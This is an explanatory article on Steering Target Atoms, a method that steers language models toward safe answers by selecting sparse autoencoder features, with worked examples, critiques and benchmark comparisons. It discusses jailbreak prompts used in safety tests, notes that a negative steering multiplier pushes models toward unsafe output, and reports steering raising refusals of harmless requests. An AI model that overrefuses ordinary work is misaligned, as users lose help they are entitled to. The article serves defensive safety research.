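# Steering Target Atoms: controlling language model behavior through selected sparse autoencoder features

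## Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and the problem STA addresses

Steering Target Atoms (STA) changes how a language model behaves while it generates text, without retraining it. Wang, Xu and colleagues, from Zhejiang University, Tencent and the National University of Singapore, introduced the method in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* in May 2025. They presented the paper that July in Vienna at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). STA uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal state into thousands of features. It keeps the features that distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones and adds their weighted sum back into the model during generation.

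The paper mainly claims that STA makes models safer than rival methods do, with a small loss of general ability. It also claims, more broadly, that this kind of steering is more robust than prompting, especially against jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's safety training). The team also reports that steering can lengthen or shorten a reasoning model's written reasoning.

### Adding text and adding a vector

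A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model uses the final hidden state to predict the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the STA experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

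Prompting and steering can both control a trained model without changing its weights. In prompting, the user or developer adds text *p* to the question *x*, and the model responds to both together. Steering changes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and leaves the text unchanged. Wang and colleagues say that good prompts take expert labor, that small changes in wording can shift the output, and that people don't understand very well why a given prompt works. These problems are reasons to look for an alternative to prompting, but they don't yet show that steering is better.

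The simplest way to get a vector for steering is subtraction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) did it with a single pair of prompts, one for a property such as love and one for its opposite. The model processes both, and the difference between the two hidden states becomes the steering vector. A single pair is noisy, though, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced it with hundreds. Their method, CAA for short, is the main point of comparison for STA. In the notation of the STA paper it comes to two lines:

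$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{pos} - \mathbf{h}_{neg}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \lambda \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{pos}$ is the mean hidden state on positive examples (such as safe answers), $\mathbf{h}_{neg}$ is the mean on negative examples, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state of the current token. The multiplier λ sets the strength of the steering.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If safe answers average (3, 1) and unsafe answers average (1, 2), the steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). If the hidden state for a new question is (0.5, 2), adding λ times this vector gives (2.5, 1) for λ = 1 and (4.5, 0) for λ = 2. With λ = −1, the same vector gives (−1.5, 3), which pushes the model toward unsafe answers.

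Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, which could push Llama 2 Chat toward or away from behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Making a vector took under five minutes on one GPU. Large multipliers damaged text quality, so the researchers used only a limited range.

### What else the difference vector carries

A CAA vector is dense, meaning that nearly all of its thousands of numbers are nonzero, and nothing in it marks which part concerns safety. Some of the unwanted content comes from the examples. If a request asks for help with a burglary, the safe answer is probably short and apologetic, while the unsafe one is a long list of instructions. The difference between them therefore includes length, tone and formatting as well as safety. Panickssery and colleagues tried to prevent this by using the same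 multiple-choice question for both prompts in a pair and changing only the answer letter at the end, so that whatever the prompts shared would cancel. STA compares whole written answers, so much less cancels.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the STA paper.) They built difference vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50 pairs per behavior and had GPT-4o-mini judge from short descriptions whether the features in each vector were related to the behavior. More than 93.6% were not, and the vectors also missed over half of the relevant features. The problem is clearly not negligible, but the exact percentage deserves little weight because the sample is small and the judge is itself a language model.

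A steering vector can also capture the wrong distinction, which is a worse problem than noise. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If most of the model's mistakes fall on one of those two labels, subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes mostly yields the difference between the labels. Adding the resulting vector can push the model toward one answer regardless of the sentences. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis, another standard technique, led to the same failure.

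Concepts also overlap inside the model, so cleaner examples would not solve everything. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was present only 10% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, so larger spaces can hold far more features this way. However, the features interfere with each other, so when one is on, others look slightly on too. Elhage and colleagues say it is very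 unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

When two directions overlap, steering along one also moves the model along the other. If safety is the direction (1, 0) and formality is the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding two units of safety also raises the component along formality by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a more serious example from earlier work, where steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

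Wang and colleagues use this entanglement to motivate STA. They propose breaking the steering vector into its component concepts and keeping only the relevant ones. This should help a good deal with the first problem, since STA can remove a feature for apologizing. It can't fully solve the second, because if a model has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and pushing along even a perfectly chosen one will disturb some of the others.

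### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the hidden states of an existing model. It turns each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. The first half is the encoder:

$$\mathbf{a} = \text{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{h}\mathbf{W}_{enc} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

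The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$ and the bias $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$ produce one raw score for each entry in the long list. JumpReLU then compares each score with a positive threshold, learned separately for each entry. A score above its threshold passes through unchanged and any other becomes zero, so no activation is ever negative. The decoder is plain linear algebra:

$$\mathbf{h}_{SAE} = \mathbf{a}\mathbf{W}_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

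Training adjusts both halves to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}_{SAE}\|_2^2 + \gamma\|\mathbf{a}\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty γ for each nonzero activation. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that these two goals conflict. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild the hidden state from small amounts of many features, and nobody could interpret the result. If the penalty is large, the SAE leaves information out. Every real SAE trades some accuracy for sparsity, and a method like STA, which works through the SAE's features, has no access to whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

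Because the decoder is linear, its output is a sum:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{W}_{dec}[j,:] + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each row of the decoder matrix is a direction in the model's hidden-state space, and the activation $a_j$ is how much of row $j$ to add. For example, a small SAE might have four decoder rows, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a bias of (0.1, 0.2). If the activations are 2, 0, 1 and 0, the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.2), or (2.7, 1.0). Apart from the bias, the reconstruction uses only two of the four features.

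The STA paper calls each feature an *atom*, its entry in the list of feature activations the atom activation, and its decoder row the atom direction. The name is a little too strong, since Wang and colleagues say that atoms are the smallest units their method can operate on but may not be the smallest units in the model.

### Finding the right atoms

An SAE is trained without labels and produces tens of thousands of atoms or more, so someone has to work out which ones matter. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes two common approaches. One is to collect the texts on which an atom is most active and have a language model describe what they share. The other is to compare average activations on examples with and without the target property. In one successful case from the report, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its reply.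 The team ranked the active features, found one for Chinese, and removed the Chinese from the reply by suppressing that feature.

Safety is harder to steer with SAE atoms because there is no reason to expect a single "safe answer" atom, and comparing average activations often turns up atoms for punctuation or common function words. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why SAE steering had been limited to what they call toy tasks, such as entity recognition and verb tense, while open-ended generation remained difficult.

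Describing the work up to 2024 as studies of subject–verb agreement and entity recognition is roughly fair, if ungenerous. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied subject–verb agreement, but they also edited a classifier by removing features that people judged irrelevant. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that track whether a model recognizes a person or a film. Those directions also affected whether the chat model refused to answer, which is closer to safety than "entity recognition" suggests. The description is least accurate for Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), who steered models toward goals such as anger, London and weddings in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. None of these papers offered a method for selecting the many atoms behind a broad behavior like answering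 safely.

Running an ordinary CAA vector through an SAE to identify its atoms can give misleading results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). The SAE is trained on hidden states, whereas the vector is a difference between hidden states. The vector may also have a negative component along a concept's direction, which the SAE's non-negative activations cannot represent. STA instead encodes the answers first, then compares how strongly and how often each atom is active in them.

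*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) appeared in the same month as STA and also used SAEs to remove noise from steering vectors. Later work supports the view that poor feature selection was a large part of the problem with SAE steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labeled SAE features using annotated datasets, whereas earlier work had used descriptions written by language models. With the new labels, SAE steering improved substantially on AxBench, a steering benchmark where it had done badly, but it still performed worse than prompting there.

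### Dependence on public autoencoders

Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to train their own SAEs, so they used existing ones. Their experiments on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, rely on Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind (2024) released that July. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that the main release has more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of hidden states and other activations to disk. For Llama-3.1-8B, the STA team used Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs from a group centered on Fudan University. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained these with a rule that keeps only the *K* strongest features for each input, then converted them to the JumpReLU form. They released the set largely so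 that others would not have to repeat the training.

An SAE fits one layer of one model, so these releases determined what Wang and colleagues could test. They had SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-9B-pt, the base model, which has only learned to predict text. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the version trained further to follow instructions, Gemma Scope covers only layers 9, 20 and 31. The paper therefore compares steering at different layers only on the base model. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had no public SAE, so the team used CAA instead. Their result on the length of reasoning is therefore evidence about steering in general, not about STA.

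More SAEs have become available since. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026 with SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, six of them base models. An STA experiment today could test many more models and layers than the original did, at least on open models. It is less certain that SAEs will keep up with new models, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team mentions in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

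## How STA chooses atoms and builds its vector

Besides an SAE for the chosen layer, STA needs only a set of questions, each with a positive and a negative answer. In the safety experiments, the positive answer is safe and the negative one unsafe. Building the vector takes averaging and counting but no further training, and the model doesn't need the SAE once the vector is built.

### From answer pairs to a vector

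Wang and colleagues run each question through the model twice, once followed by its positive answer and once by its negative answer. The SAE encodes the hidden state at each token. They then average each atom's activation over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the question. For question *i* this gives one list of averages for the positive answer, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{i}_{pos}$, and one for the negative answer, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{i}_{neg}$. The amplitude difference is the mean gap between them over all *N* questions:

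$$\Delta \mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{i}_{pos} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{i}_{neg}\right)$$

This is the same subtraction as in CAA, but on atom activations. The frequency difference ignores strength and counts the answers in which each atom *j* is active:

$$f_j^{pos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(|\bar{a}^{i}_{j,pos}| > 0\right), \qquad f_j^{neg} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(|\bar{a}^{i}_{j,neg}| > 0\right)$$

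$$\Delta \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{f}_{pos} - \mathbf{f}_{neg}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. An atom's average over an answer is above zero if it fired on even one token, so longer answers give every atom more chances to count as active. If the unsafe answers are longer than the safe ones, an atom that fires at random tends to get a negative Δf, which helps exclude it. But firing in a long unsafe answer also lowers the Δf of a real safety atom.

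An atom has to reach two thresholds, α for amplitude and β for frequency. If it reaches both, it keeps its amplitude difference as its weight, and otherwise its weight is zero:

$$a^{j}_{target} = \begin{cases} \Delta a_j & \text{if } \Delta a_j \geq \alpha \text{ and } \Delta f_j \geq \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The SAE's decoder turns these weights into a steering vector, which the model adds just as in CAA:

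$$\mathbf{v}_{STA} = \mathbf{a}_{target}\mathbf{W}_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{v}_{STA}$$

Wang and colleagues set the multiplier λ to 1 except where they say otherwise. They also rescaled the STA and CAA vectors to the same length, so that neither method could outperform the other just by using a longer vector.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four questions and an SAE with five atoms, and set α = β = 0.5. The first two columns of numbers show each atom's average activation on the four answers.

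| Atom | Positive answers | Negative answers | Δa | Δf | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | yes |
| 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.25 | no |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | −3 | −1 | no |

Atom 1 averages 2 on the positive answers and 0.25 on the negative ones, so Δa is 1.75. It is active in all four positive answers and one of the four negative ones, so Δf is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

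Atom 2 has the largest amplitude difference in the table, but all of it comes from one answer, so the atom fails the frequency test. It may reflect that answer's topic more than safety. Atom 3 also fails the frequency test, because it is active in every answer of both kinds. An atom for common punctuation could show this pattern, but so could one that tracks *how* cautious an answer is, and the rule would discard both. Atom 4 separates the two kinds of answer perfectly but is too weak to reach α. Atom 5 separates them just as well and is much stronger, but it is active only in the unsafe answers, so it fails both tests.

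If atom 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the decoder bias is zero, the steering vector is 1.75 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.05, 1.4). A hidden state of (0.5, 2) then becomes (1.55, 3.4) with λ = 1 and (2.6, 4.8) with λ = 2.

### Unsafe atoms stay untouched

STA can add atoms that mark safe answers, but it leaves out atoms that mark unsafe ones. In the example, atom 5 has no influence on the vector. Even a negative λ only moves the model away from atom 1, not toward atom 5. A plain CAA vector would contain both sides of the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

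In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare paired prompts at the last token and look for atoms that are active on one kind of prompt and never on the other. (This is Zeqing He, not Zhengfu He of Llama Scope.) During generation, they boost the atoms found only on positive prompts and set those found only on negative prompts to zero. Applied to the table above, their rule would boost atoms 2 and 4, switch off atom 5, and reject atom 1 because it activates once on a negative answer. These choices are nearly the reverse of STA's. Such a strict rule seems fragile with a large dataset, where almost any atom will fire on the wrong kind of prompt at least once.

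On 200 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B-it, the two-sided method raised the refusal rate from 94% to 100%, while CAA raised it to 99%, or two fewer refusals. The methods differed more in their side effects. Grammar errors per hundred tokens, averaged over the experiments, rose from 0.782 to 0.951 with the sparse method and to 1.181 with CAA.

Results from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) also support leaving the negative atoms alone. The paper tested subtracting the atoms most associated with failure. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, subtracting one such atom per layer raised Gemma-2 2B's score only from 44.64% to 47.86%, whereas adding the atoms associated with success raised it to 67.50%. On one multiple-choice test, subtraction cut accuracy from 14% to 0.66%. These results support STA's choice over subtraction, but they don't count against switching atoms off, as He and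 colleagues did. Subtracting an atom's direction shifts the hidden state every time, while setting the atom to zero changes nothing if it is already inactive.

### The leftover bias

The term $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$ in the formula for the steering vector is odd. The SAE adds this bias whenever it rebuilds a hidden state, but STA decodes a *difference*. If one rebuilt the average positive and negative states separately and subtracted, the bias would cancel:

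$$(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{pos}\mathbf{W}_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}) - (\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{neg}\mathbf{W}_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}) = (\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{pos} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{neg})\mathbf{W}_{dec}$$

With the formula as written, the vector includes the bias, a fixed component unrelated to safety. If no atom passed the thresholds, STA would still steer by λ times the bias. With a bias of (0.1, 0.2), the vector in the example would be (1.15, 1.6).

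Some of STA's effect could come from the decoder bias in its vector, and Wang and colleagues report no run without the bias. Cho and colleagues found that adding the decoder bias at a single layer made a model follow the required answer format better, and that adding it at many layers disrupted the model. STA steers at one layer, so it shouldn't cause this disruption.

### How many atoms survive

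Wang and colleagues don't report how many atoms they kept. For the main safety experiments, they set α and β to the values at the "top 35%" position, and for an experiment on preferring immediate rewards, they used the top 4%. Their released code points to Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 atoms. If the ranking covers all of them, about 5,700 atoms pass each threshold at 35%, and up to that many could pass both. If it covers only atoms that fired on the examples, fewer would pass each threshold.

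In these SAEs, about 91 atoms are active on an average token of the instruction-tuned model, and about 114 on the base model. STA's vector may combine thousands of atoms, far more than are normally active at once and far more than the handful of carefully chosen features that the name "target atoms" suggests. Reading through and checking thousands of atoms would be a lot of work for a person, so some of the interpretability that motivates using an SAE would be lost.

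Selecting more atoms may also make steering less effective. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, reimplemented the STA rule on Gemma-2-2B and kept a fixed number of top-ranked atoms. When they kept ten times as many, success at avoiding toxic output fell from 69.10% to 65.79%. They also ran 32 trials replacing the lower half of a top-100 list with random picks from slightly further down the ranking. Some of these mixtures beat the original list, so the ranking does not find the best combination.

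### Which threshold does the work

One baseline in the STA paper uses the SAE without choosing atoms carefully. Wang and colleagues call it SAE_AXBENCH, after the AxBench steering benchmark, and give two descriptions of it that don't quite agree. The first is that it applies CAA directly to the SAE's activations, which would keep every difference, including the −3 of atom 5. The second is that it sets α = β = 0, which would drop atom 5 and keep atoms 1 to 4 under the selection rule. Under the first description, beating this baseline would partly show the benefit of ignoring negative atoms, while under the second it would show only that higher thresholds help.

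Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing one threshold at a time. In the table below, safety is the defense success rate (the percentage of harmful or toxicity-inducing prompts that get a safe output), averaged over two test sets. They included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to check for damage to other abilities.

| Version | Base model: safety | Base model: GSM8K | Tuned model: safety | Tuned model: GSM8K |
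|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA | 83.45 | 65.05 | 97.56 | 71.65 |
| No amplitude threshold | 83.50 | 65.05 | 97.52 | 71.49 |
| No frequency threshold | 81.16 | 68.92 | 94.65 | 72.63 |
| SAE_AXBENCH | 80.98 | 69.07 | 94.58 | 72.63 |

Dropping the amplitude threshold changes almost nothing, probably because an atom's weight is its amplitude difference, so the threshold mostly removes atoms with small weights. In the example, keeping atom 4 would add only 0.1 times its direction to the vector. The frequency threshold can remove atoms with large weights, such as atom 2, and dropping it lowers safety by 2.3 points on the base model and 2.9 on the tuned one.

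Without the frequency threshold, STA performs almost the same as SAE_AXBENCH, so nearly all of its advantage over that baseline comes from counting how often atoms fire. The close match also makes the α = β = 0 description more likely to be correct, since a baseline that subtracted every unsafe atom would probably have behaved differently. The threshold also lowers the base model's GSM8K score by 3.9 points. Its contribution to safety is modest compared with that of steering itself. The unsteered base model scores 59.97 on safety, and SAE_AXBENCH already achieves 21 of the 23.5 points that STA gains.

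Wang and colleagues add that the frequency threshold needs plenty of data and that amplitude becomes crucial when data is scarce. This makes sense because, with four answer pairs, Δf moves in steps of 0.25, and an atom that happens to fire in two safe answers already reaches 0.5. But the ablation includes no runs with little data, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

The advantage of using frequency did not reliably carry over when Liu and colleagues compared selection rules on other models. On Llama-2-7B, choosing atoms by amplitude alone gave 80.80% success at avoiding toxic output, compared with 73.10% for frequency alone and 72.27% for the STA combination. On Gemma-2-2B the three were within a point of each other, and on Gemma-3-12B frequency alone did best, by 2.7 points. Their version of STA also subtracts atoms that are more active on negative examples, so this isn't an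 exact replication. Still, the gain from the frequency threshold seems to depend on the model and settings.

### Atoms that recognize and atoms that act

Both of STA's measures are based on when an atom is active, not on what happens when it is amplified. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this distinction explains much of SAE steering's poor record. They separate input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. To find output features, they amplify a feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether the words its decoder direction favors become more likely.

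Features rarely scored high on both counts. One feature in the experiments fired strongly on the word "primary" but had almost no effect on the output at moderate strength. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school" over and over. By contrast, a feature for hair produced coherent sentences about hair, although the words that activated it didn't match the words it promoted.

On AxBench, removing features with little effect on the output raised the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it from 0.293 to 0.546. STA uses the same layer of the same model, so its selection could well include many atoms that activate on safe answers without helping to produce them. However, Arad and colleagues' test measures a feature's immediate effect on particular words, which suits a concept like hair better than a broad behavior like answering safely. They found that features in middle layers often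 score low on both measures, and layer 20 of 42 is one of these layers. A strict filter there might discard atoms that influence the answer through later layers.

The two approaches are easy to combine. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a procedure that ranks features by a frequency difference much like Δf, keeps the top 300, and then discards those that hardly change the model's output probabilities.

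Cho and colleagues similarly object that most methods choose features from text the model reads and then use them to control text it writes. They instead have the model generate answers, then score those answers and measure how strongly each atom's activation correlates with success. In one version, they also steer with the selected atoms and keep only those that improve results. The objection partly applies to STA because, although it looks at answer tokens and not at the question, the model reads those answers from a dataset rather than generating them.

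STA clearly improves safety using activations averaged over all tokens, although one of their results seems to count against averaging. Their HarmBench score dropped to 0% when they averaged this way, whereas taking each atom's *highest* activation gave 67.50%. But they selected only one atom per layer, so a single bad choice could have greatly lowered the score. Their method also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In a test of different strengths, the standard setting raised these refusals from 2.37% to 21.89% while raising the HarmBench score from 46.4% to 60.36%.

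Another option is to change the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* presents a method that compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. The topic stays constant, so the selected atoms should reflect the jailbreak.

### Useful atoms that don't separate the answers

The critics so far would mostly trim STA's list. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, questions whether a useful atom has to fire more on safe answers at all. Morise starts from the probability that an atom fires on harmful answers, $p_A$, and on harmless ones, $p_B$, and measures how well it tells the two apart:

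$$j = H\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_A) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_B)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no event. In the worked example, the formula gives 1 bit for atom 4, which is active in every safe answer and no unsafe ones, and 0 bits for atom 3, which is active in every answer, safe or unsafe.

Ranking atoms by this number would resemble ranking them by the size of Δf. Morise instead passes each atom's direction back through the SAE's encoder to estimate how adding it would change the firing of all atoms. It then favors directions that move the whole pattern toward that of harmless answers and away from that of harmful ones. Atom 3, which STA would never select, could qualify if adding its direction made atom 1 fire more often.

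In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the atoms chosen this way were not concentrated among those that separate the two kinds of answer. Of the ten most influential, four responded to safety-related content or to phrases of refusal and compliance. The other six tended to fire on phrases like "Thank you for sharing". A language model judged the steered answers to jailbreak prompts and gave this method the best overall safety scores, including 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, against 4.79 for the next best. The margin is small, and Morise compared the method with other difference-based rules but not with STA. The result gives some reason to doubt that STA finds all the useful atoms, but it doesn't show that STA would score lower.

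### Whether atoms are the right units

All of these methods select from the dictionary the SAE has learned. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* collects several good reasons to share Wang and colleagues' doubt that the dictionary's atoms are the model's smallest units. Leask and colleagues found that SAE features are often not atomic and that the dictionaries are incomplete. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a chat model using a base model's training text missed the chat model's direction for refusal, so STA could not have selected it from them.

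SAEs also tend to split one concept into several similar atoms, and a threshold can then discard all of them. For example, an atom that is active in every safe answer and no unsafe one has a Δf of 1. If a different SAE splits it into ten atoms, each covering a tenth of the safe answers, each has a Δf of only 0.1. With β = 0.5, STA would keep the original atom but discard all ten of its parts, even though the model and the answers are the same.

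Liu and colleagues try to correct for splitting by adding atoms whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, with smaller weights. In their version of STA, this raised success at avoiding toxic output from 72.27% to 74.48% on Llama-2-7B and from 73.66% to 74.36% on Gemma-2-2B. Splitting seems to be a real but small part of the problem, though this method may not correct all of it. The method also depends on the quality of the atoms it starts from. In one of their lists, the top five atoms, chosen by amplitude, included one labeled as vulgar sexual language and another labeled as medical test results. The medical atom's nearest neighbor was an atom for punctuation.

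## Safety gains and their cost in general ability

Wang and colleagues measured safety on two sets of prompts. SafeEdit covers nine categories of unsafe content and wraps its requests in 48 kinds of jailbreak. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings, many of them innocent-looking, that tend to lead a model into toxic text. They checked for side effects with MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), the GSM8K math problems and a fluency score. The score is based on n-grams (short runs of words) and falls when the text repeats itself.

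The researchers steered one layer of each model: layer 24 of the Gemma base model, and layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma and of Llama-3.1-8B. The STA and CAA vectors had the same length.

### Most of the gain comes from steering itself

The table gives the defense success rate, averaged over the two sets of prompts.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | SAE_AXBENCH | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.97 | 79.88 | 80.98 | 83.45 |
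| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 83.89 | 95.12 | 94.58 | 97.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.08 | 70.74 | 71.36 | 72.23 |

STA has the best average on all three models, but CAA achieves 82% to 89% of STA's gain without a sparse autoencoder.

The tuned Gemma was safe on 97.41% of RealToxicityPrompts before any steering, so almost all of its improvement had to come from SafeEdit. There, 29.6% of the jailbreaks succeeded against the unsteered model, 8.5% with CAA and 4.2% with STA, about half the CAA rate. STA was much less effective on Llama, where about 29% of the jailbreaks still worked and its SafeEdit score was only 0.07 points above that of SAE_AXBENCH.

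Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting, without error bars. Liu and colleagues ran their version of STA with five random seeds, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The standard deviation of its success rate at avoiding toxic output was 0.71 points on Llama-2-7B and 1.53 on Gemma-2-2B. With that much variation, STA's lead of 0.87 points over SAE_AXBENCH on Llama could easily be chance, but its leads of 2.5 and 3 points on the Gemma models are more convincing.

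### The general score hides the loss in math

Wang and colleagues describe the side effects as minor. Their evidence is a general score that falls from 44.73 to 43.90 on the base model and from 51.04 to 49.12 on the tuned one. This score is a strange average, because it combines two percentages with the fluency score, which is usually between 4 and 5.5. For the unsteered base model, the calculation is:

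$$\frac{4.31 + 62.34 + 67.55}{3} = 44.73$$

Fluency could drop all the way to zero and the average would lose only 1.4 points. Including it also means dividing any loss on MMLU or GSM8K by three, when an average of the two tests would divide it by two. The GSM8K scores on their own look worse for STA:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | SAE_AXBENCH | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 67.55 | 68.54 | 69.07 | 65.05 |
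| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 75.66 | 75.21 | 72.63 | 71.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.97 | 44.35 | 43.44 | 39.35 |

On all three models, STA has the lowest GSM8K score of any method in the main comparison, including the prompts. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the drops in score amount to 33, 53 and 61 fewer problems solved than without steering. Llama lost more than a tenth of the problems it solved unsteered. CAA scores within half a point of the unsteered model or above it.

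Steering harms MMLU scores less than math scores. STA leaves the base model's MMLU score unchanged, raises Llama's by 0.2 points and lowers the tuned Gemma's by 1.8, while CAA lowers scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Steering may harm math more because a math problem takes many steps, so a small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause an error, while a multiple-choice question needs only a letter. Wang and colleagues don't investigate this.

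On the base model, STA scores 3.6 points higher than CAA on safety but 3.5 points lower on GSM8K. On the tuned model it scores 2.4 points higher on safety and 3.6 lower on GSM8K, and on Llama 1.5 higher and 5.0 lower. This may be a good trade for a chatbot that rarely does arithmetic, but it's an awkward result for a method meant to reduce side effects by removing unrelated concepts from the vector.

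Some of STA's extra safety, and some of its extra damage, may come from stretching its vector to the same length as CAA's. Suppose a CAA vector is (3, 4), where only the first number concerns safety. Keeping just that part gives (3, 0), and stretching it back to the original length of 5 gives (5, 0), so the push toward safety grows from 3 to 5. CAA with a somewhat larger multiplier might reach the same level of safety, but the main results don't show how much general ability it would lose. A fairer test would adjust both methods until they were equally safe and then compare their GSM8K scores.

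### Nobody counted the harmless requests

Wang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so their results don't rule out that STA made the models overcautious. A model that refused everything would get a perfect defense success rate. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores would fall if it refused exam questions, but not if it only refused requests such as how to kill a frozen computer process. This risk is real for this family of methods, since the SAE steering of Cho and colleagues made refusals of harmless requests much more common.

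The more recent *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this more carefully, using a new set of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. One harmful prompt asks how to pass off illicit money as small donations to a film's crowdfunding campaign, and its harmless partner asks how independent filmmakers build grassroots support. *REINS* also distinguishes refusals from incoherent output. In its tests, some earlier SAE steering methods gave fewer harmful answers only because their output had become incoherent, which a defense success rate can count as a success.

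### Stronger control costs more

Wang and colleagues also compared steering at different layers of the base model. Both STA and CAA worked best around layers 24 and 25, a little past the middle of the network. Steering at the layers where safety improved most also damaged general ability the most.

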